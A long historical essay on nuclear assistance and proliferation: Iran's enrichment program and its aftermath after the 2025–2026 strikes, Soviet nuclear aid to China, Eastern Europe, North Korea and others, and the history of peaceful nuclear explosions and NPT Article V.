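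Iran did need the fuel, but it made much more than the reactor required. Running at 5 megawatts for 300 days a year, the reactor would need roughly 19 kilograms of 20% enriched uranium annually if operators replaced fuel at half burn-up. In practice, the Argentine supply lasted more than fifteen years. By January 2014, when Iran stopped production under an interim deal, it had made about 300 kilograms, enough for some fifteen years even at full power.

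Uranium enriched to 20% is also much closer to weapon grade than ordinary reactor fuel, which is enriched to about 4%. For every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium originally used, a plant must remove about 167 more atoms to get from 4% to 90%, but only about 27 to get from 20% to 90%.

The 2015 agreement between Iran and six powers capped enrichment at 3.67% and let Iran import fuel for the Tehran reactor. The United States withdrew in 2018. Iran resumed enrichment to 20% in January 2021 and went to 60% that April, higher than the reactor's fuel required.

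### What the early assistance gave Iran

| Supplier | What Iran received | Part in the enrichment program |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United States, 1957–1979 | Tehran reactor, 5.5 kg of HEU, training | Trained staff and, after 2010, a stated reason for 20% |
| West Germany, 1975–1979 | Two unfinished reactors at Bushehr | None; Russia completed one, which joined the grid in 2011 |
| Argentina, 1993 | 116 kg of fuel at just under 20% | None |
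| A. Q. Khan's network, from 1987 | Centrifuge drawings and parts | Basis of the first machines at Natanz |
| China, 1980s and 1990s | Small reactors, natural uranium, plans for a conversion plant | Material for tests and help with making uranium gas |

Iran's centrifuges came from Urenco's designs by way of Pakistan, not from Atoms for Peace. The effect of the training is harder to assess, because many specialists left after the revolution and others, like Salehi, stayed. Iran had also paid for American fuel it never received, and France had withheld Eurodif uranium. These early grievances let Iranian officials argue that foreign supply was unreliable and that Iran had to enrich its own uranium.

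### After the strikes of 2025 and 2026

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found that Iran had failed to comply with its safeguards agreement, because it had not explained nuclear material at undeclared sites. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and on 22 June the United States bombed three Iranian nuclear sites. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors at the end of the month. Iran suspended cooperation by law on 2 July, agreed on inspection procedures with the agency in Cairo in September, and cancelled that agreement on 20 November. This sequence appears in *Text of Rafael Grossi's report to the Board of Governors* (2026), the Iranian news site Tabnak's Persian text of the IAEA report of 13 November 2026.

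Israel and the United States attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, starting a second war. The heavy fighting wound down in April, but talks on nuclear limits had not started by mid-November, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* (2026). Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections* (2026) reports that in September the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years, and that inspectors visited Bushehr but no other site.

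The IAEA cannot verify where Iran's enriched uranium is. Before the June 2025 strikes, Iran had 440.9 kilograms enriched up to 60% and another 8,599.6 kilograms enriched to lower levels. The 60% material contained about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. Grossi, the agency's director general, said in June 2026 that the "widespread impression" was that this material remained near Isfahan, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can't confirm Iran hasn't diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*.

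The bombing destroyed or badly damaged Iran's known enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow. But Iran had declared another plant at Isfahan in 2025, and no inspector has seen it. The IAEA is "increasingly concerned" about it, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Even a small plant would matter, because enriching 60% uranium to 90% takes roughly 60 units of separative work for one significant quantity, about a hundredth of the work needed when starting from natural uranium.

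The November report says the agency cannot rule out that Iran has diverted nuclear material, but it does not find that Iran has done so. Iran denies wanting a bomb and argues that it need not accept full monitoring while the United States threatens to attack. Inspectors accounted for Iraq's fuel within six months of the Osirak strike. In Iran, they have not seen the HEU for more than a year, and Grossi is now asking for "gradual measures" to let them return.

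## Soviet nuclear aid to China, Eastern Europe and client states

On 17 January 1955, thirteen months after Eisenhower's speech, the Soviet Union announced that it would offer China and several Eastern European countries reactors, particle accelerators and nuclear material for research. It later made similar offers to friendly governments in the Middle East, Africa and elsewhere in Asia, and Iraq got its first reactor through this program. China received much more than the others. Soviet engineers supplied machines for an enrichment plant there, and Soviet weapon designers explained to Chinese scientists how an atomic bomb works.

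On 29 April 1954 Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet bomb project, and Vyacheslav Malyshev, the minister responsible for the nuclear industry, wrote to Premier Georgy Malenkov that Washington was drawing Western European scientists into its nuclear work and that Moscow should organise its own allies. They suggested giving China a cyclotron, a reactor of up to 5 megawatts, 7 tons of heavy water and a few tons of uranium, at a total cost of about 56 million rubles. Ichikawa (2019), in *Reconsidering "Eternal Brotherhood"*, quotes their estimate that the reactor would make no more than 5 grams of plutonium a day, or 1.5 kilograms in 300 days. Two days before they wrote, in Geneva, Molotov had given Dulles a memorandum objecting that peaceful reactors also make weapon material.

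### China's first reactor

When Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet party leader, visited Beijing in October 1954, Mao Zedong told him he was interested in nuclear weapons as well as atomic energy, according to *Between Aid and Restriction* (Shen and Xia, 2012). Khrushchev, taken by surprise, advised him to spend the money on the economy, since Soviet bombs already protected China, but offered a small research reactor.

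Shen and Xia think Khrushchev made the offer because he needed Mao's support in the power struggle after Stalin's death in 1953. That may explain why he agreed on the spot, but not where the idea came from, because Kurchatov and Malyshev had proposed nearly the same reactor to Malenkov, Khrushchev's rival, six months earlier.

On 15 January 1955, two days before the Soviet announcement about peaceful uses of nuclear energy, the Chinese leadership secretly approved a nuclear weapons program. Under an agreement of 20 January, Soviet geologists helped China look for uranium, and China sold its surplus to the Soviet Union. A second agreement, signed on 27 April, covered a reactor and a cyclotron. The heavy-water reactor, near Beijing, first ran in June 1958. At its output of 7 megawatts, it could have made about 2 kilograms of plutonium a year, so a significant quantity (8 kilograms) would have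 taken about four years.

Training mattered more than the reactor. In March 1956 eleven communist countries founded a joint research institute at Dubna, outside Moscow, with the Soviet Union paying half the cost and China a fifth. Several leading Chinese bomb scientists worked there. In Beijing, Evgeny Vorobyev, a close colleague of Kurchatov, led a team of Soviet advisers at the Institute of Physics from May 1957. A former head of the institute told Shen that it had about 60 nuclear physicists when Vorobyev came and 6,000 when he left in November 1959, though the second figure must include technicians and other staff.

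### The enrichment plant and the October 1957 accord

The history of the enrichment plant at Lanzhou, in north-western China, makes it hard to accept Shen and Xia's claim that Soviet aid carefully avoided military uses until October 1957. In *China's Fissile Material Production and Stockpile*, Zhang (2017) writes that a Chinese delegation went to Moscow in April 1956 planning to ask only for help with plutonium, because enrichment would cost too much and use too much electricity. During the talks, the delegation asked for an enrichment plant as well. The Soviet side was surprised, but two days later it offered diffusion machines that it had just retired. The two governments signed the agreement on 17 August 1956.

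China had no power reactors that needed enriched fuel, so Moscow almost certainly knew the enrichment plant was meant for weapons. Zhang puts the plant's design capacity at about 100,000 units of separative work a year, enough for about eighteen significant quantities of highly enriched uranium (HEU).

In the accord of 15 October 1957, the Soviet Union promised China a teaching model of an atomic bomb with blueprints, equipment for enrichment, uranium hexafluoride gas to start up the enrichment plant, sample missiles, and help with a test site. That June, Khrushchev had defeated an attempt by senior colleagues to remove him. On 5 July he sent an envoy to Mao, who backed him, and on 22 July the chief Soviet adviser in Beijing told the Chinese that Moscow would help them with new military technology.

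In the summer of 1958 three Soviet weapon specialists lectured in Beijing on critical mass, the explosive charge, and the bomb's casing and automatic devices. Moscow let them describe only a 1951 Soviet design, and each could discuss only the part he had worked on. Other advisers had no clear instructions. According to a 1957 report to the Soviet leadership, some of them were afraid of giving away secrets, so they kept quiet or repeated what the Chinese had already read in newspapers.

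Counts of the Soviet specialists who worked on China's nuclear program range from 640, in a Russian source, to more than 1,000, as a Chinese deputy minister recalled. Khrushchev exaggerated when he later claimed that "we kept no secrets from them".

### The break

In August 1958 China shelled Jinmen, an island held by the Nationalist government on Taiwan, without consulting Moscow. Khrushchev had to support an ally without knowing its plans. During the fighting, an American Sidewinder missile fired by a Taiwanese aircraft landed in China without exploding. When the Soviets asked for it, the Chinese stalled for months, then handed it over without its guidance sensor.

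Soviet officials kept postponing delivery of the model bomb. They asked for a special storeroom, rejected it as insecure, then approved an improved one. By then, according to a Russian oral history, the model had sat under guard in sealed railway cars for about half a year. On 20 June 1959 the Soviet leadership wrote to Beijing that it was suspending delivery because news of it could wreck the test-ban talks with the United States and Britain. The leadership promised to reconsider in two years and argued that China would lose nothing, since it would need at least that long to produce fissile material.

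The Chinese later named their bomb project "596" after the June 1959 letter in which Moscow refused to supply a model bomb. In June 1960 Moscow also refused to share the technology for making uranium hexafluoride, and by 23 August all the Soviet nuclear specialists had gone home. Aleksei Brezhnev, a Soviet embassy secretary, later called withholding the model a blunder, because it came too late to stop the Chinese program and ended Moscow's influence over it.

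Nine of the 30 nuclear industrial projects that Moscow had promised to help China build were complete in September 1960. The following table shows what China had received by then.

| Area | Delivered | Withheld or unfinished |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Uranium | Geologists and mining equipment | None of importance |
| Uranium gas | None | Starting supply and production method |
| Enrichment | Diffusion machines for Lanzhou, and an electromagnetic separator from a Moscow institute | Knowledge of how to make the porous barriers, and experts for start-up |
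| Plutonium | 7-megawatt research reactor and early work on a production reactor | Most of the production reactor, and a reprocessing plant |
| Bomb design | Lectures on the 1951 design | Model bomb and blueprints |
| Missiles | R-1 and R-2 missiles, based on the German V-2 | The longer-range R-12 |

### From Lanzhou to the 1964 test

These gaps determined which kind of bomb China built first. The official Chinese history, translated in the Foreign Broadcast Information Service's *Selections From 'China Today'* (1988), says that the Lanzhou plant was basically complete when the Soviets left, but that workers had only dug the pit and poured the base for the plutonium production reactor. China suspended work on the reactor and concentrated on uranium.

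The Lanzhou enrichment plant still needed uranium hexafluoride gas. Chinese chemists built a pilot unit with two simple stoves, each about two metres high, and by October 1963 they had made 18.5 tons of the gas, containing about 12.5 tons of uranium. If the plant left 0.3 to 0.4% uranium-235 in its waste, it could extract roughly 40 to 50 kilograms of uranium-235 from this supply, or one and a half to two significant quantities. Lanzhou produced its first 90% enriched uranium on 14 January 1964. Technicians made one bomb core that May and a spare soon afterwards.

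The designers of China's bomb started their own research in early 1960, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024). China tested it on 16 October 1964.

### How much time China gained

Soviet leaders and scientists claimed that their help had saved China at least fifteen years, a figure that *Why Was The Chinese Nuclear Program So Efficient?* disputes. Shen and Xia conclude only that China could not have tested a bomb in 1964 without the aid.

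France, by comparison, had stronger industry and more experienced scientists than China but little foreign help, and it took fifteen years to go from founding its atomic energy commission in 1945 to its first test in 1960. At that pace, a Chinese program begun in January 1955 would have reached a test around 1970. China's second enrichment plant, built without Soviet experts, also started up in 1970. The matching date proves little, because the plant's builders could copy the first plant, at Lanzhou, and did not begin until 1966.

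A reasonable guess seems to be that Soviet aid saved China five to eight years, with the upper end allowing for China's weaker industry. Fifteen years looks too long because Chinese engineers finished the abandoned production reactor by October 1966, though they had some Soviet design work to start from.

China lost some of that gain when the Soviets withdrew. A supplementary agreement of September 1958 had called for the projects to be completed in 1959 or 1960. Lanzhou began producing weapon-grade uranium about three years after that, though some delay would have been likely even if the Soviets had stayed.

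### Reactors and fuel for Eastern Europe

Kurchatov and Malyshev, this time with Malyshev's deputy Boris Vannikov, also wrote to the party's Central Committee to recommend research reactors for Czechoslovakia and Poland, in answer to American aid to Belgium, West Germany, Norway and other countries. Each reactor would hold 40 to 50 kilograms of uranium enriched to less than 10%, or less than 5 kilograms of uranium-235. The standard American agreement of 1955 allowed 6 kilograms, so the two superpowers began with similar amounts.

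By Ichikawa's count, the Soviet Union helped its Eastern European allies set up 12 reactor research and training centres, 16 accelerators and 5 laboratories for radiochemistry and isotopes over the next ten to fifteen years. The letter also called it politically important to bring countries with uranium among the "atomic superpowers". Ichikawa takes this as a sign that the planners wanted to strengthen the bloc militarily. But a 5-megawatt reactor makes little plutonium, and Moscow never gave Eastern Europe an enrichment plant.

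The Soviet Union's interest in the uranium itself is easier to document. David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) shows that the early Soviet weapons program relied heavily on mines in East Germany and Czechoslovakia.

Czechoslovakia came closest to an independent source of plutonium. With Soviet help it built a power station at Jaslovské Bohunice that ran on natural uranium and heavy water, so it did not need enriched uranium from the Soviet Union. The station started up in 1972 and closed after an accident in 1977. By then Moscow was selling its allies a standard reactor of about 440 megawatts that used ordinary water and low-enriched uranium.

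Under the fuel contracts for these stations, the Soviet Union controlled the sensitive steps. Soviet plants enriched the uranium and made the fuel. The customer used it for about three years, let it cool in a pond for several more, and returned it by rail. From 1977 Soviet engineers reprocessed the spent fuel at the Mayak complex in the Urals, and Moscow kept the plutonium.

A 440-megawatt reactor makes roughly 100 kilograms of plutonium a year. If the fuel cooled for three years, the ponds of a single reactor would hold about 300 kilograms at any time, or some 37 significant quantities. Returning the fuel therefore limited how much plutonium built up but never removed all of it. To extract this plutonium, a government would have needed its own reprocessing plant and would have had to avoid detection by IAEA inspectors and Soviet advisers.

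The political scientist Alexander Lanoszka studied how alliances affect proliferation among American allies in *Atomic Assurance* (2018) and among Soviet allies in an article the same year. In the book, he finds that a patron can more easily keep an ally from starting a weapons program than make it stop, and that economic and technological dependence restrains an ally better than threats. Eastern Europe fits this well, since Hungary or Bulgaria could not have run a nuclear power station for long without Soviet fuel. China fits too, since it had a weapons program before it received any Soviet equipment and continued the program after deliveries stopped.

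Romania was the least dependent member of the Soviet alliance. Nicolae Ceaușescu's government bought power reactors from Canada and a research reactor from the United States for its nuclear institute at Pitești. In 1985 scientists there secretly separated about a tenth of a gram of plutonium. After Ceaușescu's fall, the new government invited the IAEA to investigate in 1992, and the agency reported the violation. The amount was about one eighty-thousandth of a significant quantity, so it was useful only as practice. The case is evidence against the view that American supply was safer than Soviet supply, because the scientists worked at a site with an American reactor and not at the older Soviet one near Bucharest.

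### Research reactors for Egypt, Iraq, North Korea and Libya

The Soviet Union sold similar research reactors to governments outside Europe whose friendship it wanted. The last column lists the dates on which IAEA safeguards agreements took effect.

| Recipient | Reactor | First ran | Fuel enrichment | IAEA safeguards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Egypt (Inshas) | 2 MW | 1961 | 10% | 1982 |
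| North Korea (Yongbyon) | 2 MW, later 8 MW | 1965 | 10%, later up to 80% | 1977 |
| Iraq (Tuwaitha) | 2 MW, later 5 MW | 1967 | 10%, later 80% | 1972 |
| Libya (Tajoura) | 10 MW | 1981 | 80% | 1980 |

The early agreements required peaceful use, but the Soviet Union did not insist on international inspection. Egypt ran its reactor for two decades before it joined the NPT and accepted safeguards. Most accounts say that Egypt asked Moscow for nuclear weapons in the 1960s and that Moscow refused. Egypt's 2-megawatt reactor would not have helped it much in building a bomb, because a reactor that size makes so little plutonium.

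Moscow set stricter terms for Libya. It wanted Libya to ratify the NPT, which it did in 1975, and the inspection agreement was in force before the reactor started. Libyan scientists still used the reactor in the 1980s to irradiate small undeclared uranium targets, and they separated tiny amounts of plutonium from some of them. Libya disclosed this to the IAEA after giving up its weapons program in 2003. That program depended on centrifuges from A. Q. Khan's network, which had also supplied Iran. As in Iraq, the Soviet-supplied reactor was a small part of a larger secret effort.

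### North Korea's path to its own reactor

North Korea was one of the founders of the Dubna institute in 1956 and sent scientists there for training over the following decades. In 1959 it signed an agreement with Moscow for a research centre at Yongbyon, about 90 kilometres north of Pyongyang. Soviet engineers built a reactor there and supplied a laboratory for handling isotopes. North Korea later said that its scientists used the laboratory in 1975 to separate a fraction of a gram of plutonium.

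The North Korean government also wanted a power station. Balázs Szalontai and Sergey Radchenko (2006), working from Hungarian and Russian archives, describe repeated requests that Moscow put off or turned down in the 1960s and 1970s. Around 1980 North Korea began building a reactor on its own. Its engineers followed the general design of Calder Hall, a 1950s British station that made both electricity and plutonium for bombs. British engineers had published a great deal about that station. The North Korean reactor used natural uranium and graphite, both of which the country could produce at home, so no foreign supplier could stop it by cutting off enriched fuel or heavy water.

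The new reactor started up in 1986 and gave off 20 to 25 megawatts of heat. Over 300 days it could make between 5 and 8 kilograms of plutonium, at least twice as much as the Soviet reactor could have made after its upgrade. North Korea also built a large reprocessing plant nearby.

Moscow tried to bring North Korea's nuclear work under inspection. In December 1985 it agreed to supply power reactors, and North Korea joined the NPT. The power reactors never arrived, and North Korea did not accept full-scope safeguards until 1992, almost five years after the treaty's deadline. Inspectors soon found evidence that it had separated more plutonium than it had declared. North Korea tested its first bomb in 2006.

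The Soviet Union contributed to North Korea's bomb mostly through training, as the United States had to Pakistan's. The Soviet reactor gave North Korean engineers two decades of practice before they started up their own. By refusing to sell North Korea a power station, Moscow avoided supplying the plutonium, but it also gave the country a reason to build a reactor that no supplier controlled. A standard Soviet station would have come with fuel that had to be returned to the Soviet Union.

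### Rivalry as the cause

Colgan and Miller (2019), in *Rival Hierarchies and the Origins of Nuclear Technology Sharing*, argue that conventional accounts do not fully explain why the United States and the Soviet Union began to export nuclear technology they had kept secret. They treat each bloc as a hierarchy in which a leading state must keep its followers loyal. In their theory, rival leaders compete through competitive shaming, where one discredits the other's leadership, and outbidding, where one offers followers more than the other does. The leaders can also cooperate when their followers' behaviour threatens both.

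The two Soviet letters are strong evidence of outbidding, because Kurchatov and his colleagues cited American aid as the reason for their proposals. The American export policy of March 1955 likewise cited Soviet competition as a reason. Each government was responding to what the other had done or what it expected the other to do next.

Their argument explains Soviet help with the Chinese bomb less well. In October 1957 the United States was not offering any ally a model bomb, so Moscow had no American offer to outdo. Shen and Xia's explanation, that Khrushchev was repaying Mao for his support, closely fits the timing of events in July 1957. It is weaker for the enrichment plant, which Khrushchev had agreed to a year earlier, though he also needed Chinese goodwill then because he had just denounced Stalin.

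Soviet cooperation with the West explains the end of the aid. In its letter of June 1959, Moscow gave its talks with Washington and London as the reason for denying China the promised bomb. This was partly an excuse, since China's shelling of Jinmen had already turned Khrushchev against the deal. But it still put an understanding with the enemy above a promise to an ally, and the Chinese leaders took it that way. From 1963 the Soviet Union also supported stronger IAEA safeguards, which it had resisted in the 1950s, and in 1968 it sponsored the NPT together with the United States.

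### Were Soviet controls tighter than American ones?

Moscow has a reputation as the stricter supplier. William Potter's 1985 article *The Soviet Union and Nuclear Proliferation* refers to its "stringent nuclear export policy" since 1958. That date is too early for China, because Soviet weapon designers were lecturing in Beijing in the summer of 1958 and the diffusion machines were still arriving in 1959. The description is more accurate from August 1960, at least for the most dangerous equipment. Moscow did not export another enrichment plant until the 1990s, when Russia sold China centrifuges for civilian use.

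The best evidence for the Soviet Union's reputation for strict control of nuclear exports is the terms on which it supplied power stations. Soviet customers had to return their used fuel, while the American agreements let a country keep plutonium for peaceful use.

For research reactors, Soviet safeguards were weaker than American ones. By 1965 American or IAEA inspectors were visiting US-exported reactors, while no outside inspectors were visiting the Soviet reactor in Egypt. The Soviet Union also raised the enrichment of its exported research fuel from 10% to as much as 80%, as the United States had gone from 20% to 93%. Around 1980 it began to limit new exports to 36%, which is still highly enriched uranium.

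Moscow also did not routinely take research fuel back. In August 2002 an American and Russian operation flew 48 kilograms of fresh 80% enriched uranium out of the Vinča institute near Belgrade, where Yugoslavia had run a Soviet heavy-water reactor since 1959. The uranium amounted to about one and a half significant quantities, and Yugoslavia had twice begun work towards a bomb. Another flight brought about 17 kilograms out of Libya in 2004. The United States paid for most of these returns and for converting some of the reactors to LEU. By the middle of the 2010s Russia had taken back more than two tonnes of HEU that it or the Soviet Union had supplied.

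## Nuclear explosions for peaceful purposes

In 1959 Moscow decided not to give China a model bomb. Nine years later, in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Soviet Union and the United States agreed not to give any other country a nuclear explosive of any kind. But they also promised members without nuclear weapons the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions, for purposes such as digging canals or freeing natural gas.

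### Project Plowshare

The idea of peaceful nuclear explosions predates Atoms for Peace. In 1949 the Soviet delegate at the United Nations, Andrei Vyshinsky, defended his country's first bomb by saying that the Soviet Union was using atomic energy to blow up mountains and irrigate deserts. A year later Fred Reines, a physicist at Los Alamos, concluded that radioactivity would rule out nearly all such uses. *The Soviet Program for Peaceful Uses of Nuclear Explosions* (Nordyke 1998) explains that the hydrogen bomb revived interest because it gets most of its energy from fusion fuel, which is cheap and leaves little long-lived radioactivity. A hydrogen bomb still needs a small fission bomb to set it off.

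The AEC set up Project Plowshare in the summer of 1957 and, according to the Nevada National Security Site (2023), announced it in June 1958. The name comes from the biblical verse about beating swords into plowshares. *“Peaceful” nuclear explosives* (Pell, 2023) counts 27 Plowshare tests with 35 explosives between 1961 and 1973.

Engineers liked nuclear explosives because they were compact and became cheaper per ton of rock as they grew. A 25-kiloton device fitted into a borehole less than a metre wide, while the same energy in TNT would have filled a sphere 30 metres across, according to Shaker (1980), in *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty*. The AEC's provisional price list of 1964 asked $350,000 for 10 kilotons and $600,000 for two megatons, which is 200 times the energy for less than twice the price. Large craters needed that energy, because at the best burial depth a crater grows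 slowly with the yield:

crater depth ∝ yield^(1/3.4)

Doubling the depth therefore takes about ten times the yield.

### Sedan, the harbour and the canal

The first Plowshare explosion, Gnome, went off in a New Mexico salt bed in December 1961 and leaked radioactive gas in front of reporters and guests from 13 nations. In the largest, Sedan, the AEC exploded a 104-kiloton device 194 metres under the Nevada desert on 6 July 1962. The blast threw out about 12 million tons of earth and left a crater roughly 390 metres wide and 100 metres deep.

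Fallout from Sedan drifted over several states. Physics Today's *Sedan nuclear test* (2016) ranks Sedan highest among American tests for its release of some isotopes, including iodine-131, which collects in the thyroid. The encyclopedia article *Sedan (nuclear test)* describes the exposure estimates as too uncertain to rank Sedan above or below George, a 1952 weapons test.

Project Chariot, Plowshare's first big construction plan, was for a harbour at Cape Thompson in Alaska. The original design called for five hydrogen devices with a total yield of 2.4 megatons, though planners later reduced it. The people of Point Hope, an Inupiat village 48 kilometres away, hunted caribou at the site, which promoters described as a wasteland. Pell describes how the villagers organised against the plan and how biologists pressed the AEC into 42 environmental studies. These confirmed that radioactivity passed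 from lichens to caribou and then to people who ate the caribou. The AEC dropped the plan in 1962 without formally cancelling it.

The next proposal was a sea-level canal across Central America to replace the Panama Canal. In 1964 Congress authorised $17.5 million for a study. Plowshare's engineers carried out more cratering tests and designed an explosive that would release fewer fission products into the air than a 20-ton fission bomb. But the fallout maps suggested that up to 30,000 people might have to leave their homes. The project may also have violated the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which allowed underground explosions only if no radioactive debris crossed the border. The AEC argued that only radioactivity above accepted health standards would count, a generous reading since the treaty doesn't mention health standards. Canadian stations had already detected debris from a 1968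 cratering test in Nevada. In December 1970 the study commission advised the government not to base its canal policy on nuclear excavation.

### Gas that nobody could sell

Some natural gas lies in rock so dense that it hardly flows to a well. A deep nuclear explosion melts out a cavity, the roof falls in, and the gas can move through the broken rock. The AEC tried this three times with private companies.

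| Test | Date | Yield | Place |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gasbuggy | December 1967 | 29 kilotons | New Mexico |
| Rulison | September 1969 | 40 kilotons | Colorado |
| Rio Blanco | May 1973 | three of 33 kilotons | Colorado |

None of the three blasts leaked, and the first two increased gas production. Rulison's well produced nearly 6 million cubic metres in a month, as much as the region would normally have produced in six years. But the gas contained tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen that operators could not filter out. The AEC would not let Rulison's owner sell the gas, and the NRC later refused permission to sell gas from Rio Blanco.

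Nordyke, who had worked on Plowshare, attributes the failure mainly to public opinion. He reports that commercial use of the gas would have given people a radiation dose of less than 1% of the natural background. That may be so, but the gas was also worth little. At the 1970 American wellhead price of about 17 cents per thousand cubic feet, Rulison's month of production would have sold for about $36,000. The original contract put the experiment's cost at $6.5 million, and the company paid nearly twice what it had expected. A routine shot would have cost less than an experiment, but a field would have needed hundreds of shots over decades. In 1976 a government official told a conference that the method was "not commercially attractive", and Plowshare ended the next year.

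### The Soviet program

In September 1958 the Soviet official Vasily Emelyanov dismissed Plowshare as a cover for continued bomb tests. By 1965 the Soviet Union had a similar program, which became much larger than Plowshare. Nordyke counts 122 explosions at 115 sites up to 1988, most of them between 2 and 20 kilotons.

| Purpose | Explosions |
| --- | --- |
| Sounding the earth's crust with seismic waves | 39 |
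| Underground cavities for storing gas products | 25 |
| Making heavy elements | 13 |
| Increasing oil production | 12 |
| Reservoirs, dams and a canal | 10 |
| Increasing gas production | 9 |
| Sealing runaway gas wells | 5 |
| Other | 9 |

Some of these uses worked. To put out a burning gas well, engineers drilled a second hole towards it and set off a device whose pressure squeezed the well shut. In seismic sounding, geologists mapped the rock below by recording the waves from a buried explosion over great distances. The Soviet state was its own customer, regulator and insurer, so its projects did not have to overcome the commercial and political obstacles that stopped Plowshare.

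The first explosion, Chagan, was also the largest. On 15 January 1965 a 140-kiloton device in a dry riverbed in Kazakhstan made a crater 408 metres wide. The minister responsible for the nuclear industry reportedly became the first person to swim in the lake that formed in it, and farmers still water cattle there. About a fifth of the radioactivity escaped into the air. Three decades later the dose rate on the crater's rim was around 150 times the local background, though readings were normal beyond 100 to 150 metres from it.

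Deeper explosions sometimes leaked as well. In 1971, Globus-1 released radioactive gas and water near a village in the Ivanovo region, north-east of Moscow, because workers had sealed the hole badly. In 1978, Kraton-3 blew out its plug and contaminated the surrounding forest in Yakutia, in eastern Siberia.

The most ambitious plan was to divert water from the north-flowing Pechora river towards the Volga and the shrinking Caspian Sea. Engineers proposed to dig 65 kilometres of canal with several hundred devices, firing up to 20 at once. On 23 March 1971 they tested three devices, each about as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. According to Bunk's *How a Soviet A-Bomb Test Led the U.S. Into Climate Science*, the blasts made a poor start to a canal and left another lake.

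### Why inspection cannot separate the two kinds of device

A nuclear explosive releases its energy in about a millionth of a second, and whether it breaks rock or destroys a city depends only on where it is detonated. A warhead also has to be light, rugged and fitted with a suitable fuse, but an excavation charge with none of these qualities would still work as a bomb in a truck or a ship's hold.

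Devices designed specially for peaceful uses could not be clearly separated from weapons either. For gas wells, Plowshare built a device less than 200 millimetres in diameter, while the American army already had nuclear artillery shells 203 millimetres across. Cratering called for explosives with little fission, and so little fallout, which some military planners also wanted. Sixteen of the tests that Plowshare paid for were for developing devices or producing heavy elements, and involved no excavation or gas extraction.

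Scientists learn from a country's first nuclear explosion whether their explosives compress the fissile metal evenly, whether the neutrons arrive at the right moment, and how far the yield differs from their calculations. These are the results a bomb designer needs, even if the government calls the test peaceful.

Inspectors can help with reactors because it takes time to turn stolen fuel into a bomb. But a state that received ten nuclear devices to dig a canal would have ten bombs as soon as they arrived. An inspector could confirm that all ten were in their storeroom but could not certify any of them as civilian. An inspector who examined the design would learn how to build a bomb and would find nothing that made the device harmless.

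Even the superpowers could not always tell whether another country's nuclear explosion was peaceful. When American and Japanese stations detected debris from Chagan over Japan, the US government took the explosion for a weapons test that had leaked by accident. The purpose of three later explosions east of the Caspian Sea remains unclear. Officially they were for making reservoirs, but nobody used the hollows for water, and Russian newspapers later reported that the real aim was to find a new site for large weapons tests. Nordyke finds this consistent with the Soviet Union's needs at the time.

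Brazil made the best case against treating peaceful nuclear explosives and weapons alike. Its delegate argued during the NPT negotiations that countries could build bombs without exploding anything, and that a country able to explode a civilian device would still need several more steps to produce a weapon. The first point is correct, since the United States dropped the Hiroshima bomb without testing the design, but it shows only that banning explosions would not be enough. The second is true of a missile warhead but much less so of a crude bomb. Japan and Italy accepted a ban on the understanding that it should lapse if anyone invented a nuclear explosive that could not serve as a weapon, which nobody has done.

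### Article V: a service without the device

American negotiators began to offer a compromise in August 1966 and stated it most clearly in the principles they set out the following March. A nuclear-weapon state would carry out the explosion for another country and keep the device under its own control. The customer would pay for the device but not for the research behind it, and could apply through an international body. Mexico then insisted on a binding article in place of a line in the preamble. The British objected that the Mexican wording might oblige them to develop a service for which they had "neither the desire nor the resources". Article V of the final treaty commits all parties to take "appropriate measures" to make the potential benefits of peaceful explosions available without discrimination and at the lowest possible charge.

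Atoms for Peace gave recipients reactors, fuel and training in return for accepting inspection. Under Article V of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, a recipient would get only the result of a nuclear explosion, such as a harbour or a gas field, and its engineers would learn almost nothing about the explosive. Suppliers could therefore share the benefits of a technology that inspection could not make safe to transfer, but the recipient would depend on the supplier's continuing interest.

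Interest in peaceful nuclear explosions soon faded. The IAEA held five technical meetings on them between 1970 and 1976. Egypt presented a scheme to generate electricity by channelling Mediterranean water into the Qattara Depression, a basin below sea level in its western desert. But the nuclear powers never negotiated the special agreement that Article V of the Non-Proliferation Treaty called for, and no country ever received an explosion under the article. Critics could fairly say that the non-nuclear states had given up a right in return for an empty promise. The right had little economic value, though, since the United States had found no profitable use for such explosions.

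India and Brazil refused the bargain because they wanted the capability itself. The Indian delegate remarked that Switzerland made no cars but would hardly give up the right to make them. India called its 1974 test a peaceful explosion and presented the results at an IAEA meeting the next year.

Brazil and Argentina also claimed the right to conduct peaceful nuclear explosions under the Treaty of Tlatelolco, which in 1967 declared Latin America free of nuclear weapons. Article 18 permits such explosions, including those with devices "similar to those used in nuclear weapons". Article 5 defines a weapon as a device with characteristics suited to war. Mexico, whose diplomat Alfonso García Robles had led the drafting, read the two articles together to mean that a state could explode only a device that was not a weapon, and held that no such device yet existed. Brazil declared on signing that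 it could explode devices of its own making, and Argentina read the treaty the same way. Shaker, who had helped negotiate the NPT for Egypt, sides with Mexico. Mexico's reading fits the treaty's purpose better, but under it the words about similar devices permit almost nothing.

The dispute mattered in practice because neither country was bound by full-scope safeguards, and in 1975 Brazil arranged to buy enrichment and reprocessing plants from West Germany. The dispute ended in July 1991, when the two governments agreed to prohibit all nuclear explosive devices for as long as peaceful and military ones could not be technically distinguished. Argentina joined the NPT in 1995 and Brazil in 1998.

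### The 1976 treaty and the test ban

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground weapons tests to 150 kilotons. Either could have evaded this limit by calling a larger test peaceful, so the treaty they signed on 28 May 1976 applied the same limit to each peaceful explosion. It allowed groups of explosions to total up to 1,500 kilotons, but only if the other side could identify and measure each one.

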